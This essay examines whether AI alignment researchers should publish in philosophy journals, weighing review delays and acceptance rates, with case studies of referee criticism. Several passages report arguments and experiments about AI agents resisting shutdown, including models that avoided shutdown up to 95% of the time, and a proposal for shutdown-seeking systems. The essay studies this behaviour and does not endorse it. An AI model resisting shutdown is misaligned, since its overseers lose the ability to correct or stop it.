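# Whether AI alignment researchers should publish in humanities journals

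## What the choice is and what the alternatives are

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. Many researchers study it by experiment, training models and watching how they behave. Others rely on reasoning alone. They start from premises about how an AI system would weigh outcomes or pursue goals, and argue to a conclusion about whether people could control it. A researcher who has finished such an argument can post it on an internet forum the same afternoon, put it on a public server for research papers within a few days, or submit it to a peer-reviewed journal. For this kind of work, that usually means a philosophy journal and sometimes a law review. Journals take much longer and reject most submissions. Researchers and funders disagree about whether publishing in one is worth the effort.

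### What an alignment argument looks like

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a large body of non-empirical research, much of which aims to identify harms that other researchers can then look for in real systems. For example, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out, for philosophers and decision theorists, the argument that a capable AI system might resist being shut down. Thornley defines alignment strictly, as creating agents that always do what we want, and grants that this may prove too hard. A more modest hope is to keep a working off-switch. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero can't resist shutdown, because it doesn't know about the switch and can't reach it. But an agent that has a goal, knows about the switch and can interfere with it might resist, since it can achieve most goals more easily if it is still running.

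Thornley makes this precise with an agent that has three options. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, people press the button with probability *g*. If it tries to prevent the press, the probability falls to *f*, and if it tries to cause the press, the probability rises to *h*. The choice affects nothing else about its future. Suppose the agent values staying on at *u* and shutting down at *p*, with *u* greater than *p*. Leaving the button alone is worth *gp* + (1 − *g*)*u*, and preventing the press is worth *fp* + (1 − *f*)*u*. The difference is (*g* − *f*)(*u* − *p*), which is positive, so the agent tries to prevent the press. By the same reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down tries to cause it.

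The published theorem is more general than this calculation because it assumes no numerical values, only six conditions on the agent's preferences and foresight. One condition is that the agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button. Two further theorems suggest that useful agents will often care whether the button is pressed, and that patient agents will accept a loss early on to control the button later.

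*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the premises rather than the algebra. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human wellbeing, may count against self-preservation. So even if survival is useful for one goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue survival overall. Inferring a risk of human extinction also requires that the agent would pursue survival in the particular situations where its actions would cause a catastrophe, which would frustrate many goals. Thorstad also gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked, to show that an agent's preferences can be different once someone has asked it to stop.

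Experiments inform the dispute but don't settle it, because much of the disagreement is about what the results imply. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A DeepMind team then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how or why to comply. Thorstad objects that a maths exercise in which nobody could come to harm provides little evidence about systems on the verge of causing a catastrophe.

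### The forum, the preprint and the journal

The main forums are LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. A post appears at once, readers criticise it in public comments, and the author can answer the same day. The Alignment Journal, a new specialist venue, compared the existing outlets in April 2026 and found that forums were extremely fast but uneven. A few posts get deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular often get no deep expert review. The journal's organisers were promoting a rival venue, so their assessment calls for some caution, but the complaint is plausible because commenters read what interests them and nobody is responsible for reading the rest.

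A preprint is a paper that an author posts to a public server, such as arXiv or the philosophy archive PhilArchive, before peer review or instead of it. It looks like a journal article and other authors can cite it like one, but nobody vouches for its argument. In February 2026, PhilArchive's *Results for 'AI safety'* listed 989 items, including one on a system for detecting motorcyclists without helmets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, which a leading philosophy journal had already published, appeared between two unreviewed manuscripts, one on why markets would keep AI safe and the other on "radiant transmission" between language models.

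Journals use peer review, which means that editors publish a paper only after taking advice from referees, specialists who are usually anonymous. The Alignment Journal's organisers say that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and that their editors and referees often do not know the alignment literature.

An author can use all of these outlets for the same paper. Thornley, for example, put the shutdown paper on PhilArchive on 23 October 2023 and also posted it on a forum. A copy went up on arXiv on 7 March 2024, and Thornley revised it a month later. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper on 8 April 2024, put it online on 19 June and assigned it to a 2025 issue. The PhilArchive copy had been downloaded 996 times while the journal version was still forthcoming.

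The useful comparison is between a post or preprint alone and the same post or preprint followed by a journal article. Forum readers and quick comments come with the post, so they don't count as benefits of journal publication. Readers also don't have to wait for the referees, so a year in review harms the field much less than it would if the author had withheld the argument until publication. The remaining drawback is mainly the time the author spends rewriting for philosophers, answering referees, and starting again elsewhere after a rejection. Journal publication is worthwhile only if the referees' reports, the fact of acceptance and the permanent published version justify that time.

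### How peer review works at a philosophy journal

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) publishes an unusually detailed account of its submission procedure. Before uploading a paper, the author removes their name and acknowledgements, refers to their earlier work in the third person, and limits the main text to 24 pages. The editors consider only one paper at a time from any author.

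The chief editors then read the paper independently and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting. They can reject it without consulting referees (a desk rejection) or pass it to an associate editor, who may also recommend a desk rejection. Desk rejections usually arrive after about two weeks and come without feedback, but BJPS lists the common grounds: the paper is not academic philosophy, contains too little philosophy of science, does not engage with what people in the field now care about, is too narrow, or is not novel enough. A sound alignment argument could be rejected on several of these grounds. Thornley concedes that the shutdown problem is more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but says philosophers should consider it because it is important and interesting, and because they have the right skills. Most alignment authors will need to give philosophers similar reasons to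 consider their work.

If the paper passes this stage, the associate editor looks for at least two referees. This can take weeks or months, because people decline or ignore the invitation and the editor may have to try twenty times or more. Referees agree to report within four weeks, but the editors cannot enforce the deadline. Referees assess the paper's interest to philosophers of science, originality, importance, competence and scholarliness, and a paper has to score highly, or come very close, on all five.

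Authors don't always receive all of the referees' criticism. Referees for BJPS sometimes send devastating remarks to the editors alone and write something gentler for the author. Res Philosophica's *What to expect* allows referees to reject a paper quickly with few comments. Otherwise, it says the journal will forward their reports unedited, except for remarks they mark for the editor only. An author who submits mainly to get criticism may therefore wait a long time and receive very little.

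The associate editor makes a recommendation and the chief editors decide, sometimes after calling in another referee. They can accept the paper, reject it, or ask for changes, which philosophers call a "revise and resubmit". BJPS allows six weeks for minor revisions and twelve for major ones. A revise and resubmit is encouraging but does not guarantee acceptance. The revised paper may go to new referees with new objections, and editors sometimes reject a paper after several rounds. The Journal of Philosophy will not reconsider a rejected paper, however heavily rewritten, unless the editors have explicitly invited another submission.

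BJPS puts the final draft online within a few weeks of acceptance, with a DOI, a permanent identifier for finding and citing it. The print version follows much later, but hiring committees and funders generally count the online version as published.

Philosophical Studies' *Aims and scope* specifies double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not learn each other's names. BJPS and *The Philosophical Review* use triple-blind review, which also hides the author's name from the editors. In principle, this anonymity should help an author with no university post or reputation.

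BJPS lets authors make a paper public before submission, but its editors warn that this slows review because they need qualified referees who do not already know who wrote it. They suggest submitting under a different title with a paraphrased abstract. Alignment is a small field, and many of the people best able to judge an argument may have read the forum post, so posting early probably adds some delay.

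A paper can be under review at only one philosophy journal at a time. This rule appears in both *The Philosophical Review*'s Submission Guidelines and *Philosophy of Science*'s Editorial Policies. Authors have to submit to journals one after another, so the waits add up. *The Philosophical Review* also excludes papers that have already appeared "in part or in whole". Anyone who has posted the argument on a forum should ask the editors whether that counts.

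The Alignment Journal is trying different rules. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced the journal in *An alignment journal*, arguing that none of the existing institutions move as fast as they could "in this era", and that preprint servers and forums mostly lack quality certification and institutional legitimacy. In April 2026 the journal planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to print a reviewer's summary of strengths and weaknesses beside each accepted article. Authors must have posted a preprint under their own names, the reverse of the philosophers' practice. The journal will consider conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", and it welcomes moral philosophy. By the summer its editors were inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

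The new journal may turn out to suit some alignment arguments, but researchers can't count on it for all of them. When a reader of the announcement asked about very speculative philosophy, the organisers worried that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new technical journal. Researchers also cannot publish the same work there and in another journal, so they have to choose between the two, which they would not have to do with a forum post.

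### What the journal might add, and what it might cost

Advocates of journal publication claim four gains. Referees may catch errors and overlooked literature that forum commenters miss. Publication may give the author academic standing, so that university researchers see them as worth reading, citing, hiring or funding. Policymakers may trust a peer-reviewed paper more than a post. And the journal keeps a fixed, citable version that people can still find years later.

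There are two main worries about publishing in humanities journals. Revising and resubmitting takes months that the researcher could have spent on new work. The paper may also reach only philosophers, when the people who most need the argument are building AI systems.

Commenters disagreed about peer review under *Publish or perish*, a forum post about academic publishing. One thought researchers could very easily believe they were making real progress with work that referees would quickly show to be duplicative or incompletely thought out. Another, who had just moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, replied that waiting for peer review is "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". That is a strong objection to keeping an argument private until a journal accepts it, but a much weaker one to posting it first and submitting it afterwards.

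AI is advancing quickly, which makes the decision more pressing in late 2026 than it was when Thornley's paper came out. In early 2024, Thornley could point to language models that sometimes expressed a desire to avoid shutdown. By June 2026, Thorstad was assessing experiments in which models kept working after a shutdown warning. An argument about agents in general may still apply after several generations of models, but the people who could use it to design or regulate the next generation have less time to find it.

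## How long journal publication takes and how often it fails

Philosophy journals reject most of the papers they receive, and authors often wait months for each decision. The available figures cover philosophy in general, because neither the journals nor the surveys count alignment papers separately. Some figures come from authors' reports on their own submissions, and others come from the journals.

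### Acceptance rates and first verdicts

By May 2026, authors had reported 743 first verdicts from *Philosophical Studies*, which published Thornley's paper, to the American Philosophical Association's long-running survey of philosophers' experiences with journals. The editors rejected 77% of these submissions outright and accepted 6% straight away. Another 12% received a revise and resubmit, and 4% received a conditional acceptance, which means the journal will publish the paper if the author makes certain changes. The editors later accepted 81% of the revised papers. Overall, they accepted about 20% of submissions and took 4.2 months on average to reach a first verdict.

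Waits vary widely. In the fifty most recent reports, from August 2024 to May 2026, sixteen authors heard back within a month and seven waited a year or longer. The longest wait was 18.6 months and ended in rejection. Five of the fifty papers were accepted, half the long-run rate.

Even the long-run rate is probably too high. Authors choose whether to fill in the survey, and they may be keener to report acceptances than rejections. Sam Andrews, who analysed the survey for the American Philosophical Association (APA) in 2024, wrote that philosophers widely believe it overstates acceptance rates at most journals. Authors' reports on the APA's page for the *Journal of Philosophy* imply that it accepts 21.6% of papers, but the journal's own count for March to May 2024 was 4 acceptances from 238 submissions, or 1.7%. The figures cover different periods, but that is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold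 difference.

Andrews thinks the survey is more useful for comparing journals. Across 1,568 reports from the five years to early 2024, first verdicts took an average of 3.2 months. The average was about a month and a half at *Ergo* and seven months at *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*.

Andrews also directs the Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP), which collects figures from journals. PJIP (2024) found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals, using a survey covering 2023 and statistics from journals' websites. This average is only weak support for the authors' 20%, because PJIP's sample includes specialist journals such as *Film-Philosophy* and *Asian Philosophy*, which are of little use to someone writing about alignment. The most selective journals accepted a far smaller share of papers: 1.5% at *Ethics*, 2.2% at *The Philosophical Review* and 3.3% at *Philosophy and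 Public Affairs*.

PJIP's figures on timing are more encouraging than the authors' reports. Desk rejections took 14 days on average at the 20 journals that supplied a figure, and external review took 95 days at 27 journals. But at 13 journals with records, only 44% of invitations to referees led to an agreement to review. In June 2026, one author reported in the American Philosophical Association survey that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* had needed more than six months to find referees and nine months to reach a verdict. The author had chosen the journal because its website suggested about three months.

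The Journal of Philosophy received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025 and had accepted only one of them by July, according to *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

That number is misleading. The editors were still considering 108 of the papers and had requested revisions to nine others. Leading journals very rarely accept a paper without revisions, so hardly any paper could have gone from submission to acceptance in six months. The count also left out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher who commented on the post, noted that the journal seemed to have accepted about 90% of revised papers the year before, and he expected it to accept around nine of the new ones. That would still be only about 2% of submissions, not counting any acceptances among the 108.

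The acceptance rate for a complete year at *Ethics* is almost the same. Another commenter, David Wallace, pointed out that *Ethics* received 510 papers in 2022. By April 2024 the editors had dealt with all but one of them and had accepted ten. So a realistic acceptance rate for the top journals is about 2%, not one in 403.

### How many submissions a paper needs

Suppose an author sends a paper to one journal after another until one accepts it. If every journal has the same chance *p* of accepting it, and the decisions are independent, the author will need 1/*p* submissions on average. At the 20.46% acceptance rate that authors reported for *Philosophical Studies*, that is 4.9 submissions. If each first verdict takes 4.2 months, the author will wait a little over 20 months.

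A 10% chance of acceptance is at least as plausible, because the reports are probably biased and five of the latest fifty were acceptances. At that rate, the author would need ten submissions and wait 42 months on average.

| Chance of acceptance each time | Average submissions needed | Average wait for first verdicts | Accepted within three tries | Accepted within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
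| 20.5% | 4.9 | about 20 months | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 10 | 42 months | 27% | 65% |
| 2% | 50 | 17.5 years | 6% | 18% |

The last row shows that submitting only to journals like *Ethics* is not a sensible plan for most papers, since there are not fifty such journals. Many authors start near the top and work down. Based on the *Journal of Philosophy*'s 2024 figures, a paper sent there first had roughly a one in sixty chance of acceptance. A rejection took about seven weeks without comments and four months with them.

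The calculation assumes that all papers have the same chance of acceptance, which is clearly false. Suppose half of submissions come from strong papers with a 35% chance each time, and half from weak papers with a 5% chance. The overall acceptance rate is still 20%, but a strong paper needs on average about three submissions and a year of waiting, while a weak one needs twenty submissions and seven years. After four or five rejections, an author should therefore think it more likely that the paper has a lasting problem, such as a topic that philosophy editors don't regard as philosophy, and should expect a longer wait than the average suggests.

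The 4.2-month figure may also overstate the wait for many papers, since desk rejections usually come quickly. Suppose editors desk-reject half of submissions and take as long as the journals report, which is 14 days for a desk rejection and 95 days for other decisions. The average wait is then about 55 days, and 4.9 submissions take around nine months. Authors can shorten this further by choosing fast journals, though those journals may suit the paper less well or be less likely to accept it.

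But neither total includes the time after the first verdict. An author who receives a revise and resubmit has to make the changes and wait for a second decision. PJIP found that publication then took another 91 days on average. Together these steps could easily add six months. An ordinary philosophy paper that eventually succeeds seems likely to take one to three years from first submission to publication, and there is a substantial chance that a paper never gets in.

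### How long two alignment papers took

Some alignment papers have gone through journal publication much faster. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, ran a fellowship for philosophers working on conceptual problems in AI safety. Fellows posted several drafts on the Alignment Forum to get feedback, in the series *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. For two papers by fellows, we can compare the dates of the public draft and the journal version.

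One of them is Thornley's paper, which CAIS listed among the fellowship's drafts. The other, Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson wrote their forum draft for the midpoint of the fellowship. *Philosophical Studies* accepted both papers.

| Paper | Public draft | Accepted | Published | From draft to acceptance |
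|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley, *The shutdown problem* | 23 October 2023 | 8 April 2024 | 19 June 2024 | five and a half months |
| Goldstein and Robinson, *Shutdown-seeking AI* | 2023, at the fellowship's midpoint | 30 December 2023 | 2024 | less than a year |

Thornley's paper was online in the journal eight months after its first public draft, much faster than the 20-month estimate, so journal publication doesn't have to be slow. But two papers from one fellowship, both in the same journal, are very weak evidence about what most authors will experience. The table also omits any papers that fellows failed to publish. The eight months are counted from the public draft rather than from submission, so the journal itself may have taken less time.

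### Which arguments go out of date

AI systems can improve a lot in 20 months. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would double at least once during the average wait for a single journal decision. Over 20 months, they would double between five and six times, a roughly fiftyfold increase.

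The comparison is limited because METR's doubling time mainly describes software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Progress on tasks that need judgement looks weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So facts about what AI systems can do change fastest while a paper is under review, and it would be wrong to conclude that the philosophical questions change fifty times as much.

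How much the delay matters depends on what the argument assumes. An argument that relies on current models being unable to plan, deceive or work for days without help could be obsolete before the referees report, as could a paper whose main contribution is to interpret one experiment. Thorstad's discussion of the shutdown experiments will probably need new examples soon, though the objection to relying on maths exercises applies equally to newer models.

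By contrast, new models can't make Thornley's proofs wrong. If an agent's preferences meet the stated conditions, the conclusion follows, however capable the agent is. New models can affect whether the theorems matter in practice, because real systems may or may not meet those conditions. Better models may even make such an argument more relevant, since a theorem about agents that can interfere with a shutdown button had few real examples when most systems lacked that ability.

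Many papers contain some claims that could become outdated during a long review and others that are less likely to. For example, Goldstein and Robinson propose giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. They argue that developers might be able to do this through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the right behaviour. That claim depends partly on how companies train their models, which could change before the paper is published. They also argue that such a system would avoid some of the usual reasons for seeking power and resources. This claim depends on how goals relate to one another, so a new training method wouldn't necessarily affect it.

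Authors can reduce the problem by confining facts about current systems to examples, which they can easily replace during revision, and keeping them out of the main argument. The final version of Thornley's paper, for instance, cites robotics research from 2024, which did not exist when the first draft went online. This approach helps less when an argument is aimed at a particular decision. If a legislature will vote on a bill in six months, a journal article about the bill will probably arrive too late, and a post or preprint would be a better use of the author's effort.

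### Waiting time and working time

Authors can work on something else while a journal has their paper, so the hours they spend working on it matter more than the wait, and those hours are much harder to estimate. The survey of authors records how long journals took to reply, and PJIP collects review times from journals, but neither records how many hours authors spent. There is no good average, and any individual researcher's estimate will depend heavily on the paper.

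An author submitting to a philosophy journal has to read the philosophical literature on the topic and explain how the argument relates to it. Forum posts often assume readers know terms that a philosophy referee may not, such as "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off), so the author may need to rewrite large parts of the text. Each new journal can bring new requirements. *The Journal of Philosophy* takes papers of up to 12,000 words, while *Analysis* publishes only papers of 4,000 words or fewer, so moving a long paper from the first to the second would mean writing it again. If an editor invites a revision, the author must also answer the referees' objections and often add replies to the paper.

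Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that preparing a forum argument for philosophers takes four working weeks, each further submission takes two days, and a revise and resubmit takes two weeks. With 4.9 submissions, the total is about 38 working days, 20 of them spent on preparation. With ten submissions, it is 48. Halving the chance of acceptance therefore adds only about two weeks of work, though it doubles the wait from 20 months to 42.

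The conclusion changes if the author rewrites the paper substantially after every rejection, because the amount of rewriting affects the total time more than the number of rejections does. Three weeks of changes before each new submission would bring the total to about 18 weeks at a 20% acceptance rate and 33 weeks at 10%, which is most of a working year spent on an argument that forum readers already have.

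How long a submission takes to prepare also depends on where the author starts. Thornley had already developed much of the material for an alignment prize, and wrote the paper for philosophers. Submitting a paper like that to a philosophy journal may take little extra work. An author who starts with an informal post full of forum vocabulary and has never read the relevant philosophy should expect to spend much longer than four weeks.

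Waiting is still a problem for people with deadlines. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, one philosopher described having papers tied up for over a year at key times on the job market while trying to get into a prestigious journal. A 12-month wait matters much less to a researcher with a secure post at an AI safety organisation than to a graduate student who needs a publication before applying for jobs next autumn.

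### Longer queues in 2026

Most of the figures above come from before 2026, and the queues have probably got longer since. Josh Dahl runs ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle submissions. His *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that journals on the platform received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. The smallest journals had the largest rise, at 81%. Editors were already rejecting more papers without review, with desk rejections rising from 1.69 per acceptance in 2022 to 2.49 in 2025.

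ScholarOne handles journals in every field, so we can't tell from its figures what happened in philosophy. Douglas Portmore, an editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, reported in the comments on Daily Nous' *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors* (2026) that the journal had received 378 submissions by the start of July and would probably pass 700 for the year. That would be at least 37% more than in 2022. Other commenters suggested that universities in Europe, Latin America and China now put more pressure on philosophers to publish in English, so AI is not the only possible cause.

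AI is clearly one cause of rising submissions in some fields. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, ran an AI detector on 6,957 submissions from a five-year period. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while writing quality had fallen. By the end of the period, the editors classed more than 40% of new submissions as mostly or entirely AI-written. Editors in writing studies and applied linguistics reported even faster growth at recent conferences, with submissions doubling or tripling in a year, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026).

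The best estimate for philosophy is Max Noichl's, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), that about 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Noichl tested papers from *Philosophers' Imprint*, *Ergo* and two preprint archives, using a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022. The 12% includes papers that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI, so it doesn't measure how many papers AI wrote. The share among submissions could well be higher, since editors presumably reject the worst examples. Portmore had noticed only "a few" obvious cases at *Ethics*. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quoted an editorial by Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, that described a batch of ten or more submissions that made little sense and often came with false university affiliations.

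The effect on a serious paper's chances depends on the quality of the extra submissions. A journal with a fixed number of pages can't accept more papers when it receives more. If submissions rise by a third and every paper competes on equal terms, a 20% acceptance rate falls to about 15%, and the average number of submissions before acceptance rises from 4.9 to 6.5. But if most of the extra papers are bad enough for editors to reject in a few minutes, a good paper has nearly the same chance as before, though it waits longer for a decision. The growth in desk rejections suggests that editors are screening out many of the extra papers, but Dahl's data can't separate weak machine-written papers from honest ones that the journals had no room for.

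Some philosophy journals have temporarily stopped taking new papers. The Journal of Philosophy closed to new submissions on 16 January 2026 and planned to reopen on 17 August, but still took revised papers that its editors had requested. Its stated reason was a backlog of accepted papers, so the closure is not good evidence that AI-written submissions had overwhelmed the editors. *Utilitas*, a journal for work on utilitarianism and related moral theory, announced a pause around 1 July because it was between editorial teams and had a backlog of papers to review. Christopher Woodard, an outgoing editor, mentioned the difficulty of fitting the work around growing university duties. The Philosophy of the City Journal's *Pause in submission acceptance* (2025) attributed its pause to a lack of staff.

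*Utilitas* gave no date for reopening, and the *Journal of Philosophy*'s August date was only a plan, so authors should check that either journal is open before preparing a paper for it. For most alignment papers, losing one very selective journal for seven months makes little difference to the chance of eventual acceptance. The shortage of editors and referees matters more, because it can slow every journal on an author's list.

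Preprint servers have had trouble too. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers on AI topics in November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that for about three months the server turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, but considered some empirical work on AI in society case by case. The ban would clearly have covered an alignment argument, however good it was.

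## Whether referees improve or correct alignment arguments

Peer review reports usually stay private, so it is hard to tell whether referees catch mistakes that forum readers miss. In the five cases below, enough of the criticism is public to judge how good it was.

### Two ideas called "extrapolation"

In a 2004 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, worked out how the essay would have to change for a journal and found that Yudkowsky had used "extrapolation" for two different things.

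In Yudkowsky's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. You guess box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense you want box B, even though you are about to pick A. Philosophers would describe this as a distinction between means and ends. The diamond is your end, the thing you want for its own sake, and box A is only a means to it. More information would change which box you choose, but you would still want the diamond.

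Growing up in closer contact with other people could change the ends themselves; for example, you might stop caring about diamonds. Muehlhauser thought that combining these two ideas without justification would keep the paper out of mainstream journals.

The distinction affects what the AI may do. If it corrects a mistake about means, it gives you what you already want, and you would agree as soon as you saw inside the box. If it acts on the ends you would have had after a different upbringing, it might give you something you now find pointless or repugnant, and its designers would need some other reason for overriding you. Philosophers have written a great deal about what people would want if fully informed, and Muehlhauser suggests starting with David Sobel's work. Much of that literature is relevant to the example with the boxes, but it doesn't settle which changes in a person's ends count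 as improvements.

Some of Muehlhauser's other corrections only replace one word with another. Yudkowsky wrote "spread" where philosophers would write "uncertainty", and "muddle" where they would write "inconsistency". Those changes would make the essay easier for philosophers to read but wouldn't expose any mistake in it.

This is only indirect evidence about referees. No journal had considered the essay, Yudkowsky hadn't written it for one, and Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal. Muehlhauser found the problem by reading philosophy and posted the correction on a forum. But the essay was seven years old by then, and a philosophy referee would probably have raised the same point in the first report.

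### Functional decision theory

Decision theorists study how a rational agent should choose. Their work bears on alignment partly because an AI, unlike a person, may know its own code. Under causal decision theory, one of the two leading views, an agent should choose the act that would cause the best results. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that the agent should instead ask which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results.

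They illustrate the difference between causal and functional decision theory with two people who reason identically and must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does. The other person reasons the same way, so both get $1,000. A functional decision theorist cooperates because both people will do whatever their shared procedure recommends, so each gets $1,000,000 if it recommends cooperating and $1,000 if it recommends defecting.

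Evidential decision theory, the other leading view, also recommends cooperating, because its rule is to choose the act that would be the best news. But that rule seems to go wrong in a case where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. It recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining can't prevent the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory recommends smoking in this case and cooperating in the other, so they argue that it does better than both rivals.

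Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed "Functional Decision Theory" for a journal and recommended major revisions. The paper had already been revised once and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published much of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is wrong, but did not treat that as a reason to reject the paper. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and rarely blackmails anyone who won't. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls that advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral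 premises.

The reasons for asking for revisions were different, and they are mostly good ones:

- **Yudkowsky and Soares ran two questions together.** For much of the paper they seem to ask what would happen if the agent performed a certain act. Elsewhere they ask what would happen if the theory recommended that act. In the blackmail case, refusing looks good because the blackmailer would probably have stayed away, but then there would have been no demand to refuse. So the theory can't simply be comparing the results of paying and refusing.
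- **They relied on impossible suppositions.** A decision procedure, understood as a mathematical function, can't have a different output from the one it has. On the usual logic, anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that one of the boxes contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no full account of such suppositions. But they also claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem from causal decision theory, and Schwarz pointed out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities, which an impossible supposition may destroy.
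- **They didn't justify their measure of success.** Someone who already faces the blackmailer does better by paying. Over a lifetime, people who refuse might do better, because fewer blackmailers approach them. Yudkowsky and Soares said that their theory "outperforms" its rivals without giving a measure that the rivals' defenders would accept.
- **They misdescribed other views and left out earlier ones.** Schwarz asked how the theory related to proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The 2017 preprint does list Gauthier among people with similar ideas, so the journal may have received a different version, but a name in a list doesn't explain how the theories differ.

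Forum readers defended functional decision theory. One of them, in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, went through Schwarz's claims and found several of them unfair or wrong. A commenter on Schwarz's blog made the better point that the theory may recommend paying a small demand after all if the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of how they would respond. Schwarz accepted this, but replied that the theory still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. The exchange made the objection more precise, but had little bearing on the decision to reject the paper, which depended mainly on how clearly and accurately Yudkowsky and Soares had presented the theory.

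The *Journal of Philosophy* did accept a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. It was not a corrected version of the rejected paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced it in March 2017, seven months before Yudkowsky and Soares posted their preprint. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported the journal's acceptance 32 months after that announcement, and the paper appeared in May 2020.

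An anonymised manuscript of the paper deals with rival theories much more carefully. Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored almost all the detailed versions of causal decision theory. Levinstein and Soares take up one of the best developed, by James Joyce, and test it on a known puzzle in which Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted your choice perfectly and will be waiting in the city he predicted. You value your life at $1,000.

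If you are 90% sure that you will stay, fleeing looks better, with an expected value of $899 against $100 for staying. But once you expect to flee, you should also expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better. In Joyce's version, you keep adjusting your expectations until the two options look equally good. If *q* is the probability that Death is in Damascus, this happens when 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q* − 1, so *q* is 0.5005. Joyce then permits either option, so you are allowed to pay a dollar to die in Aleppo, which Levinstein and Soares reasonably call an odd verdict.

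In the manuscript's abstract for *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that both leading theories "face fatal counterexamples". In the published abstract (2020), they write only that the theories "face counterexamples". Referees may have asked for the weaker wording, but their reports are not public. If the manuscript is the version first submitted, most of the careful work on rival theories was done before any referee saw the paper, and Levinstein probably deserves more credit for that work than the journal does.

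Because Schwarz published the report, other philosophers could answer it. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, took up the worry about impossible suppositions. Most agents don't know exactly what procedure they use. For them, supposing a different output can just mean supposing that they had used a different procedure, which is possible. Schwarz had suggested something similar. The problem is harder for an AI that is certain of its own code, but Kocurek argues that it is solvable even then. If Schwarz had kept the report private, as referees normally do, only the authors and the editors would have learned from it.

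Experts can also criticise a paper without refereeing it. The philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) on LessWrong, partly because academic decision theorists had said little publicly about the theory.

### Shutdown-seeking AI

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and we can compare the forum draft of their proposal, the comments on it and the published article. They make such a system useful by putting a barrier between it and its off-switch. Its developers might, for instance, lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe in return for work. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, which would also warn the developers that it had become dangerous.

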